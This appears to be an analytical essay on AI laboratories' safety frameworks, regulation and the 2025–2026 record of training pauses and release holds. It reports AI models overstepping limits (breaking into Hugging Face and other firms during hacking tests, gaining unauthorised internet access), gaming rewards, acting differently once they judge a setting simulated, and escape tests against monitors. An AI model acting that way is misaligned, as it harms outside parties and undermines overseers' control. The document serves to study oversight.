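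This argument has some merit. A careful company that pauses loses money and influence, and a company with worse safeguards may release a similar model a few months later. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it despite such losses.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises could be trusted. He also argues that if the company best known for caution can't make such a commitment, other companies have a good excuse not to try.

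Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on the day Hegseth pressed it to drop its two limits on military use. It kept those limits that week at the risk of losing some customers, whereas a pause in training could have put it behind every competitor. This suggests that a company finds it easier to turn down a customer than to stop improving its product.

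Later that year, after the pledge had ended, Anthropic still chose to postpone a training run. It now decides case by case whether to wait.

### Permission to follow a careless competitor

OpenAI never removed its rule about halting, but its framework has a clause that could weaken its safeguards. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

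- conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies had a similar provision in a footnote. Its 2026 policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept when it updated the policy that April.

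The reasoning behind such clauses is that safeguards achieve less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. Many attackers will use the competitor's model. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then prevent few attacks while still inconveniencing honest customers.

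But staying more careful than the competitor is easy if the competitor is careless. On these figures, OpenAI could drop from 95% to 51% and still meet the third condition. The first condition should prevent that, because some attackers would have used only OpenAI's model. But OpenAI decides whether the extra risk is meaningful. If several companies adopted this clause, the least careful could influence everyone's safeguards.

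The clause is also easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker can switch to a competitor's model, but a model that escapes from one company's computers adds to the danger regardless of what other companies have released.

### Why one laboratory's caution may not be enough

If *n* laboratories could each build a dangerous model, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that they all hold back is 0.9ⁿ.

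| Number of laboratories | All hold back | At least one goes ahead | Caution each needs for a 90% chance that all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 99% |

With ten laboratories, somebody will probably build the model even though each is quite careful. Each laboratory faces a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead, so it may see little point in holding back. If it becomes less cautious and the others reason in the same way, the risk that somebody builds the model grows.

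Laboratories read the same research and may see the same warning signs, so their decisions are not independent. This can make it more likely that they all hold back. Suppose the danger is so clear in 80% of cases that every laboratory holds back, and in the other 20% each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. Each laboratory then holds back 90% of the time overall, and the chance that all ten do is about 80%, compared with 35% if their decisions were fully independent.

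Shared information can also make things worse, because laboratories that all rely on the same flawed test may all miss the same danger. Competition adds to the risk. Once one laboratory goes ahead, the others have less to gain by waiting and may go ahead too.

Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members want the best for the world, they may judge the action's value differently, and the most optimistic member will act.

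Suppose a new model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −10. Five laboratories estimate its value at −25, −15, −10, −5 and +5. Their average estimate is right, but the fifth laboratory builds the model because its estimate is positive. The chance that at least one laboratory will make this mistake grows with the number of laboratories.

One of the paper's examples is geoengineering, where any of 20 countries could cool the planet by itself. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which members of such a group become less willing to act alone. They could discuss their evidence before deciding, require stronger evidence before acting because the most optimistic member tends to act, or defer to a majority or an institution.

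This advice fits AI laboratories only in part. If the fifth laboratory is mistaken, the other four might persuade it by sharing their evidence. But it may also expect to make a fortune by being first, and better evidence won't remove that incentive. A binding rule deals with both problems if it covers every laboratory that could build the model.

The curse also works in reverse when each member of a group can veto an action. If ten regulators could each block a model, and each independently blocked safe models 10% of the time, a safe model would have only a 35% chance of approval. Designers of a system for stopping AI development therefore have to consider how many people can block development as well as how many can proceed with it.

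### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

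He added more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
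4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

The fifth principle would give someone outside the company the power to stop development. The fourth would also slow development directly. If each generation of models helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, even if training took no time.

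Anthropic already hosts such evaluators, but its waiting period is only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A sceptic could see the gap between two weeks and two months as evidence that the company is insincere. The gap would also make sense if Anthropic would accept a long wait only when its competitors had to wait too. Amodei argued that the public is endangered if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, which is the same problem as in the table.

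A law that bound only American companies could shift the work to China. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. The plan's safety therefore depends partly on how well the export controls work. President Trump instead uses Chinese competition as an argument for lighter rules.

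OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared capability thresholds, with each company showing that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next one. They also wanted limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safety techniques improved.

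Laboratories need a common measure to share thresholds, and OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The company did not specify who would enforce the limits.

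Some critics of Amodei's plan feared that tighter rules would protect established companies from competition, while others thought the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

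The two sides disagree mainly about whether safety research can keep up. If a few extra months per generation are enough to make each model safe, Amodei's plan keeps the benefits of AI and avoids much of the danger. If nobody knows how to control a far more capable system, a waiting period only postpones the problem, unless the authorities are willing to block training for as long as it takes.

### Laws that require a published framework

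Governments have so far mostly required companies to write, publish and follow frameworks. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' voluntary policies.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that ignores its own published rules therefore risks a penalty as well as embarrassment, which should discourage decoupling between rules and practice.

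But under the California law, companies choose their own thresholds and can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain why. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their broader promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document.

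The 2026 document shows that laws can affect which dangers a company covers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, but the 2026 document covers "harmful manipulation", a closely related risk.

Under California's law, an AI company still decides which abilities are too dangerous to build. The American rules on dangerous pathogens go further, because officials defined which research is prohibited.

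## What AI laboratories did when thresholds were crossed or controls failed

The best evidence about AI companies' safety frameworks is what the companies did once a danger appeared. Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least 16 occasions on which they stopped work, held back a model or tightened its safeguards. (In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data.)

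| Date | Company | Trigger | What stopped or changed | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Threshold: possible help with weapons | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Released with them |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Threshold: models nearing High in biology | Stronger safeguards and security | No halt reported |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Threshold: first model treated as High in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards | Released with them |
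| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Staff saw a model gaming its rewards | Three days of training discarded | Training restarted from an earlier point |
| Feb–June 2026 | Anthropic | Concern about the Mythos model's hacking ability | General release | About four months |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Faults in training environments | Changes to RL environments | About a month; faulty ones returned once fixed |
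| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Incident: unwanted actions during internal use | Staff access to a long-running model | Length undisclosed; limited access restored |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Incident: Hugging Face | A research prototype | No return reported |
| July–Aug 2026 | OpenAI | The same incident, plus early evidence about Astra | RL training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
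| 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Threshold: Astra possibly Critical | Astra work without stricter controls | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Incidents during hacking tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments; most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| 1 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Threshold: Astra designated Critical | Access to its strongest hacking abilities | Restricted rollout from 3 September |
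| 20 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Incident: a model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days; resumed on 1 October |
| 28 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Failed release standard | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | A higher standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January |
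| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse not ready | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended |

### What happened at the thresholds

In the first cases, laboratories added safeguards but did not halt development or release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and worked with outside experts in June 2025, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, also with added safeguards.

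OpenAI did more in response to Astra, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The next day it announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. By OpenAI's account, a significant number of these jobs were still paused on 18 August. It let others continue, and gave safety research priority when moving work to the more secure systems.

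On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore considered the condition for ending a halt already met when it made the designation. Four days earlier it had restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks building the safeguards and had paused part of the work without waiting for certainty, so it wasn't necessarily evading the rule. But the rule never forced a complete stop, partly because the company chose when to make the finding that would trigger one.

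Two days later OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give wider access later to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

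### What happened after the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

The company also stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each run before letting it resume. It paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

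During these weeks OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers, which would be a continuing expense in addition to the short delay.

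OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff saw a model designed to work alone for long periods take unwanted actions that its release tests had missed. The company withdrew access, built new tests from those failures and retrained the model. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour but still missed some minor cases. The company then restored limited access.

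Anthropic's summer pauses came after it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests built by a partner, and after the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended its riskier RL environments, the sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules a model practises on, for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

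Anthropic had intervened twice before without an outside incident prompting it. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by piling on disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

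OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

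OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

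### Many delays and almost no endings

The next table sorts the 16 cases by their strongest reported effect.

| Strongest effect | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ended work on a model | 1 at most | OpenAI's research prototype |
| Interrupted or delayed training | 7 | Anthropic in February, April, August and November 2026; OpenAI's July–August and September pauses, and its pause of some Astra work |
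| Delayed or limited release or access | 5 | Mythos; OpenAI's long-running model; Astra; GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's November release hold |
| Added safeguards only | 3 | Anthropic in May 2025; OpenAI in June 2025 and February 2026 |

The boundaries are rough. Anthropic's April freeze, for instance, may have slowed training without stopping it.

None of the 16 cases ended a line of development. OpenAI hasn't reported using the prototype again, but the methods behind it may still be used in other models. GPT-6.1 Astra had a successor within two months. Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell, but no AI company similarly gave up on building a dangerous ability.

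In several cases, laboratories did change their technical design. Anthropic repaired the environments that had rewarded cheating, and OpenAI added alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended) at more stages of its reinforcement learning runs. These changes could matter a great deal because, unlike restrictions on customers, they affect what a model learns.

### Did incidents matter more than thresholds?

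Sceptics about capability thresholds can find support in this record, because only one of the seven interruptions to training, the pause of some Astra work, began with a threshold. Incidents led to three others, faults that staff noticed led to two, and Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had raised its own standards. Anthropic also made at least three of its four interruptions after dropping its promise to pause.

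The thresholds also hadn't ensured that the controls missing in July were in place. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training runs it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run with tools. Its framework focused mainly on what a model could do, but the company also needed to know which tests were running, what they could reach and whether anyone was monitoring them.

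Defenders of thresholds reply that OpenAI could act quickly in August because it already had a definition of Critical, tests for it and a rule that covered development. This is a good argument, because OpenAI paused some Astra work within a day of its finding, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Unlike an incident, a threshold can prompt action before anyone is harmed. In its August announcement, OpenAI also cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the incident should not get credit for the whole delay.

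The timing makes this hard to test. OpenAI reached its finding about Astra less than a month after the break-in, when it was already rebuilding its security under public scrutiny. Without the break-in, it might have paused less. The three earlier threshold cases, which followed no such incident, led to safeguards but no reported halt. But two of those cases involved OpenAI's High level, where its framework doesn't require safeguards during development, so they aren't a fair test of what it would do at Critical.

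The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI used the threshold to identify which model to worry about, and learned from the incident that its ordinary controls were too weak. A company that relied on incidents alone would discover such weaknesses only after other people had been harmed. If OpenAI had relied only on thresholds, it would probably have taken longer to close the gaps in monitoring.

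### How much the pauses slowed development

OpenAI paused training twice between mid-July and 1 October, for a total of 25 days. The first pause covered only certain training, and smaller projects continued while the largest run was on hold.

Anthropic's longest training delay began in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wanted the time to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal.

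Just before this, METR had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, which probably slowed its progress less than a complete stop would have.

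A six-week delay could be long enough for a company to lose its lead over a rival, as Amodei argues. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If he is right, a delay of weeks gives a company time to fix a leaking test environment, but not to work out how to align such a system.

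The commercial cost is also uncertain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. The company's shares closed almost 16% higher on 30 November, the day he announced the pretraining delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently weren't alarmed by it.

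There is little sign that one company's pause stopped its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Anthropic must have prepared the release earlier, so the pause didn't prompt it, but customers who wanted a new model could still buy one.

On 30 November Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones exempts safety research. The exemption is sensible, but much research serves both safety and the improvement of later models, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

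More restrictive options were under debate at OpenAI and Anthropic in November, including keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones, according to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees thought that certain unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company had announced such a policy. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, which the summer's incidents had already shown.

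### What outsiders have confirmed

Almost every date and duration in the first table comes from the company concerned. Outsiders have confirmed more about the incidents than about the pauses.

Hugging Face itself detected the July break-in, about a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in its own test. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case.

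On 22 October the same two organisations reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The organisations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's account changed as it investigated. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the outside systems were real, and that Mythos 5's conduct was especially worrying. Anthropic admitted that it should have been more careful about inferring what a model believed from what the model wrote.

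Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed one incident from January. The outside review helped before it began, because staff found the missing records while preparing material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The agreement with Anthropic gives METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

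Other incidents became public only because somebody asked about them. In September, after inquiries from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The 16 cases therefore can't show how often AI companies stop work, or how often they should have, because a company that never looks for problems would have no entries in such a list.

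A pause is even harder to confirm. The techtrenches.dev commentary points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. But on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, the company had told prospective investors in a legal filing that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. False statements in such a filing can have legal consequences, so it is stronger evidence of a delay than a blog post, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been ready to start on time.

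Computer records could settle some of these questions. By November OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff track the jobs the company's models are running and stop them quickly, according to Inc. Russia. An independent evaluator with access to those records could tell which runs had stopped and for how long.

### Should a training run need a safety case?

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a safety case before a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training.

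A safety case reverses the burden of proof. A capability threshold lets a company continue until tests indicate danger, whereas a safety case requires it to stop until it can give good reasons to think the work is safe. With a threshold, the engineers working on the through-wall breathing sensor could continue until the device detected somebody through two brick walls. With a safety case, they would first have to explain why nobody could take the next prototype out of the laboratory and use it on an occupied flat.

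For an AI training run, the process might go like this:

1. The company makes a specific claim, such as that the model won't cause serious harm outside the company during the next month of training.
2. It gives its reasons. The model can't reach outside systems, monitors would catch an attempt, and the model is unlikely to try.
3. It supplies evidence for each reason, including the results of trying to break its own controls.
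4. It lists findings that would reopen the case, such as signs that the model has learned to cheat.
5. A reviewer accepts the case or stops the run.

This could have helped OpenAI before July. A sceptical reviewer might have asked why the company didn't monitor every run with tools, and OpenAI would have had to give a reason or extend the monitoring.

Yet the Hugging Face incident and all four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened during evaluations, so a rule that covered only training runs could have missed them. Anthropic acknowledges that its security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A safety case should therefore cover every setting in which a frontier model can use tools, whether the company calls it training, testing or internal use.

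A reviewer may also have poor evidence. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. In a simulation of that incident, which the company built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic couldn't say how worrying the lower figure was, because the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. A reviewer would have to decide whether 30% showed progress or was a reason to stop.

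Results can also go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's simulation of the July incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while an earlier model tried in 56% of runs. Four weeks after publishing that result, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, partly because of unauthorised behaviour. A model can also change within a single run, as Anthropic found in February. A safety case written once at the start could be wrong a few days later, so the list of findings that would reopen it is essential.

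OpenAI's September pause shows how hard it would be to write a convincing argument. After its agents tried to break out, the company reported finding no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, but a reviewer would also want to know about routes that were harder to exploit, because these models are unusually persistent.

The proposal would add little if the company that wrote the case could also approve it. The new American policy on pathogens avoids this problem by using a national review body. An AI equivalent would need enough access to check the evidence and enough authority to stop the run. It would also need to work fast, because a slow review could leave very expensive computers idle and create pressure to approve weak cases.

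OpenAI could test the idea on its own past work. Someone could use records from June 2026 to write the safety case the company might have made for the work that led to the break-in, remove identifying details, and mix it with cases for work that caused no trouble. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would then decide which work to stop. If they approved the dangerous work as readily as the rest, safety cases of this kind would probably add paperwork without much protection.
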